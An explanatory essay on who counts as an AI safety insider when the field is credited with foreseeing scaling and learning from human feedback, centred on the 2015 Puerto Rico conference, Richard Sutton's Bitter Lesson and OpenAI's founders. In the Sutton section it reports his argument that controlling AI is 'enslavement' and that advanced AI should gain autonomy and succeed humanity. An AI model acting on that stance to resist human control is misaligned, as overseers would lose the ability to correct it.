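# Who counts as an insider when AI safety is credited with early predictions

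## The claim that AI safety saw it coming, and what must be settled before counting

AI safety is a field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. It took shape in the 2000s, mostly outside university computer science, around a few small institutes and blogs. Mainstream machine learning researchers, who built learning systems at universities and companies for reasons other than catastrophic risk, mostly paid it little attention. Now that those systems work, people often credit the AI safety community with recognizing early that adding computation and data would keep making AI better, and that developers would train models on human judgments of their output. Whether the community deserves that credit depends a good deal on who belonged to it. Many of the people involved belonged to both groups, joined one of them late, or rejected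 the safety label.

Dylan Matthews (2026) makes the claim in *The AI people have been right a lot*. As a journalist in 2015, he went to EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and found the attendees preoccupied with AI. He then argued in Vox that a technology that didn't exist was distracting them from the world's poor. He now calls that argument plainly wrong and says he has much more trust in the people "who were predicting transformative AI and associated dangers over a decade ago". He also calls this "a blunt heuristic" and notes that people in the community disagree a great deal with one another. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, similarly thinks early rationalists were far more right about AI progress than the academic consensus was, and he no longer puts that down to luck.

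Neither of them is talking specifically about scaling or human feedback. According to Matthews, the people he met shared an openness to the idea that AI could matter hugely, would probably improve quickly, and might upend social and economic life. Someone could hold all of that in 2015 with no view on how the systems would work. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came two years later. So the general claim could be true and the two technical ones false, or the other way round.

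### The two predictions

A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them slightly, example by example, until the network makes smaller errors. Scaling means improving AI mainly by using more parameters, data and computation, with few new ideas about how thinking works. The gains turned out to be surprisingly regular, so researchers can fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training computation. It often takes the form L = a·C^(−b), where L is the error, C is the computation, and a and b are constants found by experiment. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the remaining error by about 11%. "Scaling will work" can mean several things. Hardly anyone in machine learning would have denied that more computation helps. It is a bolder claim that scaling will beat cleverer design, and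 bolder still that it will bring AI to human-level ability.

Learning from human feedback addresses a different problem. For many tasks, nobody can write down what makes an answer good, though most people can recognize a good one. Usually, a model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices are used to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers, so that a wider gap between two scores means a person is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then adjust the original model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, until its answers score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did much to turn raw text predictors into usable chatbots. Claims about what someone foresaw can be vague here too, since the idea that machines will have to learn what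 people want is much older than any proposal to train them on pairs of answers. There is also a greater risk than with scaling that people who invented a method and put it to use will be credited with predicting it, without anyone noticing the difference.

### Three communities that overlap

The rationalists gathered around blogs, above all LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They tried to reason better, paying close attention to probability and their own biases, and Yudkowsky's writing led many of them to worry about AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to do the most good. It took its name in 2011, first became known for giving to global health charities, and grew into a major source of money and people for AI safety. AI safety researchers, who do the safety work itself, early on worked at places such as Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence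 Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Later, AI companies set up their own safety teams.

The overlap is large but incomplete. Asked whether they are effective altruists, LessWrong readers who answer the site's survey split roughly three ways between yes, no and "sorta". Effective altruists are also divided about AI. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that among about 250 people actively working on EA causes, roughly 35% disagreed that the movement's turn towards the long-term future, including AI risk, had been a good thing, and about 30% agreed. Researchers who run a larger survey of the movement disputed that the community was lukewarm about this turn. In their data, the most engaged members rank AI risk and biosecurity highest, and the less engaged lean towards nearer-term causes. Both results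 may be accurate for their own samples, but in either case, knowing that someone is an effective altruist is a poor guide to whether they worry about AI.

### Four membership rules

Under the work rule, someone is an insider if their research or job aimed to prevent an AI catastrophe. This is the easiest rule to check, because papers and job titles are on record, and it reserves credit for people who gave up time for the cause. But it excludes people who took the risk seriously while working on something else. In 2015, Matthews met Amanda Askell, then a philosophy doctoral student, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal. Both became prominent in AI safety, but neither worked on it full-time that year.

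Under the belief rule, an insider is someone who has said that AI might cause a catastrophe. This identifies what was unusual about the group in the 2000s, but it is far too broad for the 2020s. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at AI conferences, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), reports that more than half of the 1,580 respondents in a 2024 round, mostly academics with no company affiliation, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. A 10% threshold would therefore move about half of mainstream machine learning researchers from the outsider group to the insider group.

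People still use belief as a marker of who is an insider. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half expected machines that outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI calls this profile fairly common within the AI safety community. It probably is, but the pessimism would also fit a great many conference authors, so the early date is more distinctive.

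Under the self-description test, an insider is anyone who claims to be one. This avoids applying the label to people who have rejected it, which matters because some of those credited with early predictions have done so. But the incentives to claim the label change over time. Calling oneself an AI safety person could hurt a young academic's standing in 2012 and might help win a grant ten years later, even if the person's views and work had not changed. The test also can't classify people who never said whether they were insiders, which was most people in the early years.

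The association rule identifies insiders by their shared conferences, employers, funders and mailing lists. It catches influence that leaves no other trace, such as when a researcher hears an idea over dinner and publishes it years later without mentioning the source. But it also includes anyone who once took part, and the forecasts of old acquaintances. Matthews mentions the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists who flourished in the 1990s, as a case where this style of speculation went badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote on the Extropians' mailing list, so an association rule that reaches back that far counts many failed predictions along with the successful ones.

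### Two reference dates

Each of these rules can be applied as of the day of the prediction or as of today, and for some people the two dates give very different answers. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work that became deep learning. As Alexander recounts, he left Google in 2023 to warn the public full-time, and put the chance that his invention destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Ten years earlier, he was about as central to mainstream machine learning as anyone. Today he is an insider by belief and arguably by work. A count that uses today's date credits the safety community with his decades of confidence in neural networks, which he developed without its help.

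Classifying people by their status today can also hurt the community's record. Matthews now works for the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety, which makes him an insider by association. His 2015 article, in which he suspected that effective altruism was making a mistake by turning to AI, would therefore count as an insider's miss.

The institutions have changed too. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. If that is even partly right, a tie to effective altruism in 2026 is a less reliable sign of whether someone is independent of the industry than it was in 2015.

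It is fairer to classify people by where they stood at the date of the prediction, because the question is whether those who were already worried about AI foresaw more than those who weren't. This is hard to do because few people left a dated statement of their views, so the classification often rests on an old blog post or a line in a biography.

### What to count

A count also needs a unit, which could be people, papers or organisations. The choice matters most where groups mixed. If two of a paper's six authors worked on safety, counting by person gives the safety community two hits and mainstream machine learning four. Counting by paper gives one hit, and a further rule must decide whether crediting it to the safety community requires one insider author, a majority, or an insider as lead author. Counting by organisation is even less precise, since staff may not share a founder's worries.

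To be useful in a count, a prediction should have a known date, be specific enough that it could fail, and be on public record. "AI will be a big deal" has no deadline, and hardly any course of events would have refuted it within a decade. Benjamin Todd (2026) gives a better example in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so anyone can check that his forecast was too low and by how much.

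Todd does the same for whole groups. Professional-grade forecasters and the general public were the furthest behind events, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He has no separate row for the AI safety community, and adding one would be awkward because the same people appear in several rows. Todd himself co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. The most striking miss he lists comes from a December 2024 survey, in which the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. By October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. More than half the respondents to the same survey gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance, so under the belief rule a large share of the failure belongs to insiders rather than the mainstream.

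Misses also matter because a list of hits shows only that some people in a group were right. To show that the group was better at foresight, one needs to know what share of all its members' predictions, including forgotten ones, were correct. Matthews doesn't try to calculate this in his essay, which is a personal account of changing his mind.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

One event shows how much the two groups already overlapped. From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in San Juan on the future of AI. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme, the organisers and a captioned group photograph. All three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year before, sat on the scientific organising committee. Jaan Tallinn, a founding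 engineer of Skype who also gave money to MIRI, helped pay for the conference. The photograph's caption names 79 people, eight of whom come up often when people assign credit for scaling and human feedback. The conference programme and the biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show how each of the eight was described at the time.

| Person | Description in January 2015 |
|---|---|
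| Nick Bostrom | Oxford philosopher, known for work on existential risk and AI safety |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI; panellist on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student in theoretical computer science who blogged about AI and philanthropy |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX and Tesla who had pointed to potential risks from advanced AI |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind founder with doctoral research on models of superintelligent machines |
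| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind founder, leading Google's general AI efforts |
| Ilya Sutskever | Google research scientist working on neural networks |
| Richard Sutton | Alberta professor, known for reinforcement learning |

Eleven months later Musk and Sutskever were among the founders who announced OpenAI.

If association is the test, all eight are insiders. That result reflects the breadth of the test more than anything about them, since the organisers had set out to bring AI builders together with people from economics, law and ethics, and Google's general counsel is in the photograph too. The biographies are also an unreliable guide to how people describe themselves. The biography of Geoff Anders, who ran a small research institute, calls him a member of the effective altruism movement, while that of Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to start the movement, describes his research on population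 ethics and doesn't mention the movement.

A narrower boundary dates from the following week. On 11 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which had supported the conference, announced an open letter on AI research and sorted its signatories into groups. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) labels Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, "AI safety researchers". It lists DeepMind's founders with the AI scientists and company staff, and Musk with the centre's own advisers. Two of the eight people in the table carry the label. The announcement named only well-known signatories, so Christiano may be absent just because few people had heard of him. Signing also doesn't establish what anyone believed, because the letter asks for AI that is "robust and beneficial" and doesn't mention extinction.

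So between two and eight of these eight people count as insiders, depending on the definition. Musk qualifies by his stated beliefs, and Christiano qualifies by his work if blogging counts as work. Legg was classed as an AI builder, even though he helped organise the conference and sat on the intelligence explosion panel with Yudkowsky. Sutskever and Sutton qualify only if attending is enough.

What the eight told one another in San Juan can't be used as evidence of their predictions, because the organisers barred the press and promised that nobody's statements would be shared without permission. The Future of Life Institute did post slides for two of the eight, Bostrom and Sutton, and Sutton's talk was about how and when people would create human-level AI.

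## Richard Sutton and the Bitter Lesson

Sutton's slides from San Juan contain most of an argument that became famous four years later. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on his website, Sutton argued that AI methods that can use growing amounts of computation end up far ahead of methods built on human expertise. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview for his own podcast, Patel called the essay perhaps the most influential in the history of AI and said people have used it to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning. He opposes much of what people in AI safety are trying to do.

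### The argument of the essay

Sutton starts from the falling price of computation. He thinks most researchers work as if their computing power will never increase, in which case almost the only way to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the task. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better. The hand-built knowledge then becomes a drawback, because it has taken up the researchers' time and made their programs too complicated to use the extra computation well. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but says that in practice people become attached to one of them.

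His first example is chess. In 1997 a program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, except that programs also learned to judge who was winning by playing against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers had built systems to look for edges and other features they thought important. Modern neural networks keep only a few general assumptions, such as that the same pattern can appear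 anywhere in an image, and perform much better.

Sutton draws a four-step pattern from these cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, and this always helps in the short term. Later, progress levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning. He calls the lesson bitter because the approach people preferred loses. He advises building in only the methods that let a system make discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made.

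Sutton's essay is not about language models. He doesn't mention GPT-2, an early one that OpenAI had announced a month before, and says of work on language only that statistics and computation had gradually come to dominate it. Someone who took the essay seriously in 2019 would have been more willing to train a bigger network on more text, but wouldn't have learned from it that predicting the next word was the task to scale, or how much a tenfold increase in computation would improve the results. Sutton also gives no dates. He writes about what happens "eventually" and "in the long run", so a decade of disappointing results could not prove him wrong.

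It is also a narrower claim than the slogan "scale is all you need". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast interview with Sutton and a former student, Sutton says that AI does need fancy algorithms, but ones that get better with more computation. The essay supports "scaling will work" in the sense that scalable methods beat hand-built ones. Sutton doesn't claim there that existing methods, made larger, will reach human-level ability.

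### The same argument in January 2015

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the essay was not a response to events in 2019, and that he had written versions of it and given a talk at least a year earlier. The argument appears earlier still in *Creating Human-level AI* (2015), which Sutton presented in San Juan. One slide, headed "We have seen this story before", covers chess, Go, language and vision. In each field, Sutton argued, people had wrongly thought that human ideas or human-written rules were the key. For vision, he wrote, what mattered was "big data sets, many parameters, and long training". Those are close to the quantities in the scaling laws that researchers published five years later, and nothing in the 2019 essay is as specific.

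Another slide contrasts two ways of making AI. In design, engineers use their intuitions about how human intelligence works to build something that works similarly. In what Sutton calls meta-design, they supply only general principles and algorithms and leave the rest to computation and data. Sutton reads history as showing that design has always been more appealing in the short run and meta-design more successful in the long run. This is the argument of the Bitter Lesson, though the slide doesn't use that name.

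Sutton showed where the computation would come from by reusing a chart that the roboticist Hans Moravec drew in 1998. It plots the computing power that $1,000 buys, which Sutton describes in his caption as doubling every 18 months. At that rate, computing power per dollar grows about tenfold in five years, a hundredfold in ten and ten-thousandfold in twenty. A researcher could reasonably ignore that growth when planning a two-year grant, but not when planning a career. The chart's date also shows that part of the case for scaling is older than AI safety as an organised field.

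Unlike the essay, the slides contain a forecast with a date. Go programs had been improving steadily since the mid-2000s, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo search, which judges a move by playing out many sample games from it. Sutton projected from this trend that a computer would be world champion in 2025. In March 2016, fourteen months after the talk, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. Sutton was right about the direction, but his date was about nine years too late. His projection was based on progress in one general method, search, whereas AlphaGo combined search with deep learning. AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, was a former student of Sutton's.

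Sutton also put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never come. He gave the same odds for 2030 and 2040 ten years later, in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* (2025). Repeating the 2030 figure with only five of the original fifteen years left implied faster progress. If the chance is spread evenly over the years, it rose from 1.9% a year to 5.6%. Hu's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026) reports that Sutton said in July 2026 that human-level AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years. It is too early to score any of these forecasts.

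### Sutton under the four membership rules

Sutton looks clearly like an insider only under the association rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's programme, he gave one of the four overview talks on the first morning of the San Juan conference and sat on a panel the next day. When he wrote "The Bitter Lesson", he was leading an Edmonton laboratory for DeepMind, whose founders had helped organise the conference.

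Sutton, however, is not among the earliest signatories of the open letter that followed the conference. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the version printed in *AI Magazine*, lists them in the order they signed, and they include the other seven people in the table of eight from San Juan, Christiano and Sutskever among them. Sutton is also not among the prominent names on the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, although it has more than 11,000 signatures and he may have added his later. His absence is weak evidence about his views in any case, because the letter was mild enough for Facebook's head of AI research and Google's research director to sign.

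Sutton is an outsider both by his work and by how he describes himself. He has spent his career studying how machines learn from reward rather than how to prevent a catastrophe. He told BetaKit that he dislikes the term AI safety, that "the doomers are out of line", and that his greatest fear is AI becoming a scapegoat for the world's problems.

Sutton is harder to classify by belief. In 2015 he had every trait that Matthews admired in the effective altruists he met that year. Sutton thought people would very probably create human-level AI, with a significant chance of it happening in his audience's lifetimes. He thought they should take this into account when planning their careers. He even agreed that controlling it would be a serious problem, but he thought trying to control it was a mistake.

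Sutton called this "the enslavement problem". He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not for coercion, and he told the conference that "many here are trying to make slavery work". He considered it morally wrong and thought it would fail, because superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. He proposed sharing power instead. He thought people should accept that they won't control every AI, set up social, legal and political arrangements for living alongside AIs, and give up their sense of entitlement.

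A rule that counts anyone who has said AI might cause a catastrophe as an insider would include Sutton, because he warned that AI could turn against people who tried to enslave it. That would be strange, since his warning was directed at the people the rule is meant to identify. The rule works better if it also requires insiders to think that people should try to keep AI under control, or at least make sure it shares their values. Sutton questions both. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event where he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI autonomy one day.

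He set out his reasons most fully in the interview with Patel. He argues that no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AI, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. Many people who fear AI would accept most of those premises, and some would give them as the reason for their fear. Sutton sees the arrival of designed minds as a major transition in the history of the universe, and he encourages people to think positively about it and perhaps to regard AIs as their offspring.

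Patel accepted the premises but replied that kinship is not enough, since Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have little control over what happens anyway, that humanity's record is poor, and that anyone who wants to dictate the long-term future will come into conflict with others who want a different one. But he agreed that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. This brings his position somewhat closer to Patel's, but it leaves open Patel's question about what values the successors would have.

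In 2017 Sutton was one of five Canadian researchers who wrote to the country's prime minister asking for a ban on autonomous weapons (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada*). If believing that AI could cause any serious harm made someone an insider, he would count, but so would the more than 200 members of Canada's research community who backed the letter. He opposes the measures that people in AI safety often favour. *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he attributed calls for a pause, safety requirements and limits on computing power to fear, and compared them to speech restrictions and tariffs. In September 2025 he told a conference that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

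The reference date makes almost no difference for Sutton, though it matters a lot for Hinton. Sutton held these views in 2015, before he wrote the essay, and he still holds them.

### Whether he foresaw language models

By his own account, Sutton did not expect language models to work as well as they do. When Patel asked what had surprised him most in his career, he first mentioned how effective neural networks were at language, because "language seemed different". He still found this gratifying, because he saw it as another win for simple general methods.

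Sutton isn't sure that language models are an example of the Bitter Lesson. They use massive computation, which fits, but they learn from text that people wrote, which he regards as a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. Because the internet is finite, he expects systems that can learn from their own experience to scale further and overtake language models. That would make language models one more case of an approach based on human knowledge doing well for a while and then being overtaken. In May 2026 he told an audience at MIT that "we just have to see", as reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

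This is a stricter standard than he applied in the essay. Speech recognizers learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and the vision networks of 2012 learned from photographs that people had labelled. Sutton counted both as victories for computation over human knowledge because they replaced researchers' theories about hearing and seeing, even though they still used human-made data. Language models likewise replaced hand-written grammar but still learn from human text, so judging by the essay's examples, they look like a clear case of the lesson.

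Sutton has consistently preferred experience to human data, and he held this stricter standard before language models succeeded. In 2015 he listed "learning without labels" among the things AI researchers increasingly wanted, and his own plan was to have robots generate the data they learned from. "The Bitter Lesson" also ends with a wish for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have discovered. But most of the essay contrasts general methods with hand-built ones, and that is the part people usually credit.

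Reinforcement learning has since made the distinction between the two kinds of learning less clear. Developers have a language model attempt problems many times and reinforce the attempts that a checker marks as correct. In 2025, Patel pointed out to Sutton that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the method could not be extended to other domains. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because finding a proof means computing consequences towards a clear goal, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from the world.

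The mathematical evidence has become much stronger since then, because language models trained with reinforcement learning did much of the work of solving the hundreds of problems that Todd mentions. Human text has so far been an excellent starting point in mathematics, contrary to Sutton's warning that people who start from human knowledge get locked into it and then lose to more scalable methods. Yet his side of the argument deserves some of the credit, because the models used trial and error to get past imitation, and he spent his career developing that kind of learning.

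It is less clear how far this will carry over to other fields. Developers hope to get around the limited supply of internet data by generating artificial training data, which Sutton calls a big mistake. His former student Khurram Javed explained to Sequoia Capital that somebody has to decide which artificial data are good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. A program that checks proofs largely removes that bottleneck in mathematics. Javed's counterexample is a drone that navigates by echolocation, for which engineers would first have to work out what the right data were. Sutton also objects that a language model's parameters stay fixed once it is in use, a complaint that solving more problems would not answer. The model can take notes, but it doesn't keep learning as a person does in a new job.

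Sutton's own alternative to language models has yet to produce comparable results. OaK, for "options and knowledge", is a design for an agent that sets itself problems, learns skills for solving them, and builds a model of the world from experience. The Tech reports that he couldn't show large-scale examples, because neural networks still tend to lose old knowledge, or the capacity to learn, when training never stops. In July 2026 he and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, which according to Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, hopes one day to create an agent that runs on 20 watts. OaK may eventually overtake language models, but as of late 2026 the essay's general claim has held up better than Sutton's doubts about the language models that made it famous.

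### Who can claim the essay

AI safety's only claim to *The Bitter Lesson* is its association with Sutton, which is weak. He gave an overview talk in San Juan, but a law professor and an economist also gave talks that morning, and the same standard would make them insiders too. Counting Sutton would also credit the community with the work of someone who told its members directly that their project was a form of slavery.

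Mainstream machine learning has the better claim to Sutton, since he built learning systems and was not motivated by fear of catastrophe. But he wrote the essay to criticize his own field, which he thought was still making the same mistake in 2019. He told Patel that he is content to be out of step with it for decades at a time. In 2015 he described research on artificial general intelligence as "outsider AI", whose members thought the mainstream had lost sight of its ambitions. He called this an insult, "all the more so for being largely true". Counting by person therefore credits mainstream machine learning with correctly predicting that scalable methods win. It would be wrong to infer that the field as a whole predicted this, because the essay describes how often its members favored other methods.

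Some insiders reached similar conclusions. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has said that his own scaling hypothesis is basically the same as Sutton's. These insiders may deserve credit of their own, but that doesn't make Sutton's essay an AI safety prediction. Independent discovery is also harder to establish because Yudkowsky, Christiano, Musk and Sutskever were all at the conference where Sutton gave his 2015 talk.

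## The founders of OpenAI

Musk and Sutskever were both in San Juan, and by the end of 2015 they had helped Sam Altman start OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. Its founders said they wanted advanced AI to turn out well, and within two years they were planning to spend ever larger sums on computation. The AI safety community can claim credit for one of the most important early bets on scaling if the founders were insiders, but for much less if they were mostly deep learning researchers with backers who worried about AI.

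On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) announced two co-chairs and nine founding staff. Greg Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the announcement that human-level AI might do society enormous good, but also enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly".

| Founder | Work before OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk (co-chair) | Head of SpaceX and Tesla |
| Sam Altman (co-chair) | President of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups |
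| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Neural networks for images and translation, at Toronto and Google |
| John Schulman | Reinforcement learning, as a doctoral student at Berkeley |
| Andrej Karpathy | Image recognition and captioning, as a doctoral student at Stanford |
| Durk Kingma | Networks that generate new data, as a doctoral student in Amsterdam |
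| Wojciech Zaremba | Deep learning, as a doctoral student at New York University |
| Trevor Blackwell | Robotics, and a partner at Y Combinator |
| Vicki Cheung | Software engineering at Duolingo |
| Pamela Vagata | Software engineering at Facebook |

Musk and Altman came to OpenAI because they were worried about AI. Sutskever, Schulman, Karpathy, Kingma and Zaremba came from deep learning. Brockman and the last three people in the table were engineers, and Brockman is the only one of those four who is often mentioned when people assign credit.

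The founders recruited for research talent. Brockman drew up a list of the field's best researchers with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and hired from it. In his emails about hiring, Brockman wrote at length about salaries and rival offers, although Altman thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission". Some of them gave up a lot of money. Zaremba later called the competing offers "borderline crazy", according to *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024), and Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). This is good evidence that they cared about something besides pay, but the mission included open research and building human-level AI as well as avoiding disaster, and any of these could have attracted them.

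### Musk and Altman worried first

In February 2015, Altman wrote in the first part of a blog post called "Machine intelligence" that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the second part, he called for regulation. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. So by early 2015 Altman held the safety community's central belief and was asking its members for comments.

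On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He therefore thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published.

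Musk traces OpenAI to a quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his 2026 testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting. This is Musk's own recollection, given eleven years later in a lawsuit where it helped him. But his worry about AI predates OpenAI, since he had already attended the San Juan conference and was advising the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk before the company existed.

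Musk was also afraid of who would control AI. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Someone could fear a DeepMind dictatorship without thinking that AI would escape human control. Musk feared both, so he meets the belief rule whichever fear it requires.

Neither man seems to have had much of a view about scaling in 2015. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. According to a March 2024 post by OpenAI, Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion because the smaller figure would sound "hopeless". He was comparing the $100 million with what Google and Facebook were spending, and had not worked out how much computation human-level AI would need.

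### What Sutskever believed about large networks

Sutskever did have a view before OpenAI existed. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he dates it to about 2010 or 2011, after his colleague James Martens trained a network with ten layers. This recollection would be weak evidence alone, but Sutskever acted on the view in 2012, when he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton trained a larger image recognition network than anyone had before and easily beat the competition.

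Two years later he applied the same approach to language. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, 2014), he used one network to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and a second to turn the numbers into French. When he presented it that December at NIPS, the field's main conference, he told the audience that a big enough dataset and a big enough network guaranteed success. The same conference honoured the paper in 2024, and Sutskever showed his old slides again. He thought the claim had held up, if read charitably. He also expected developers to stop training ever larger models on internet text, because the supply of that text is limited.

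Sutskever explained the reasoning behind the slide in a guest post, *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, which he dated 8 January 2015, three days after the San Juan conference ended. He argues that a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, and a person can recognize a face in a tenth of a second, so the brain has time for only about ten steps in a row. A network with ten layers also takes ten steps, so if it is large enough, it should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. Sutskever admits that this is only a plausible hypothesis, since real neurons may be more powerful than artificial ones.

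He then asks how much data such a network needs. If it has N parameters, each stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32N) different networks of that design. A 1984 theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant implies, roughly, that the number of examples needed to choose reliably among candidates grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The base-2 logarithm of 2^(32N) is 32N, so a network with a million parameters needs about 32 million examples, or 4 million if only four bits of each parameter matter. The data needed therefore grows in proportion to the size of the network rather than exponentially.

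The remaining step is to find good values for the parameters. Sutskever had no proof that ordinary training would find them, and he noted that the problem is intractable in theory, but training worked in practice. He concluded that researchers should collect the data and train the network until it solves the problem, which "it probably will, if our neural network is large and deep".

This is a real scaling prediction, with a mechanism and a date, and it is more specific about networks and data than anything in Sutton's slides from the same week. It is also narrower than it sounds, because the argument from the brain covers only tasks that people do in a fraction of a second, such as seeing and hearing. Sutskever also asked for a large set of examples labelled with the right answers. Language models mostly learn from unlabelled text, which is a form of unsupervised learning, something he called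 "completely mysterious and incomprehensible in my opinion".

It's also unclear whether Sutskever was ahead of his field by then. In August 2015, while still at Google, he told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that with a very large, deep network and a lot of data "you will almost necessarily succeed", and added that everybody now knew this. He probably exaggerated, since Sutton was still criticizing the field four years later. But if the people around him at Google mostly agreed, then the prediction was common in one part of mainstream machine learning, and he took it with him to OpenAI.

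### From ideas to computation

Believing that large networks solve perception is different from believing that scaling leads to human-level AI. In February 2016, two months after the launch, Musk wrote to Sutskever that AI did not sound "super hard" and that linking many networks together might be the right approach. Sutskever replied that "we lack key ideas" and that large computer clusters, though well worth having, played "a less important role" than ideas from top people.

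Sutskever had changed his emphasis by the summer of 2017. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a team combat video game, by having it play against itself, and the program kept improving with more computation. On 12 June Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training, within a month or two. Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to ensure that computing power was "not a constraint".

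A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer memo. He argued that the oldest and simplest ideas about AI, neural networks, had been right all along but had needed modern hardware to work. "Each year, we'll need to exponentially increase our hardware spend", he wrote, but he thought human-level AI would ultimately require less than $10 billion in hardware. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster overall. His immediate request was to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, for at most $12 million plus running costs.

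The same memo lists ideas that were still missing, such as how to make a system curious or how to get it to apply what it learns from one task to another. Sutskever claimed that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had hardware fast enough to test them in a week or so. This is closer to Sutton's argument than to the view that existing methods only need to be scaled up.

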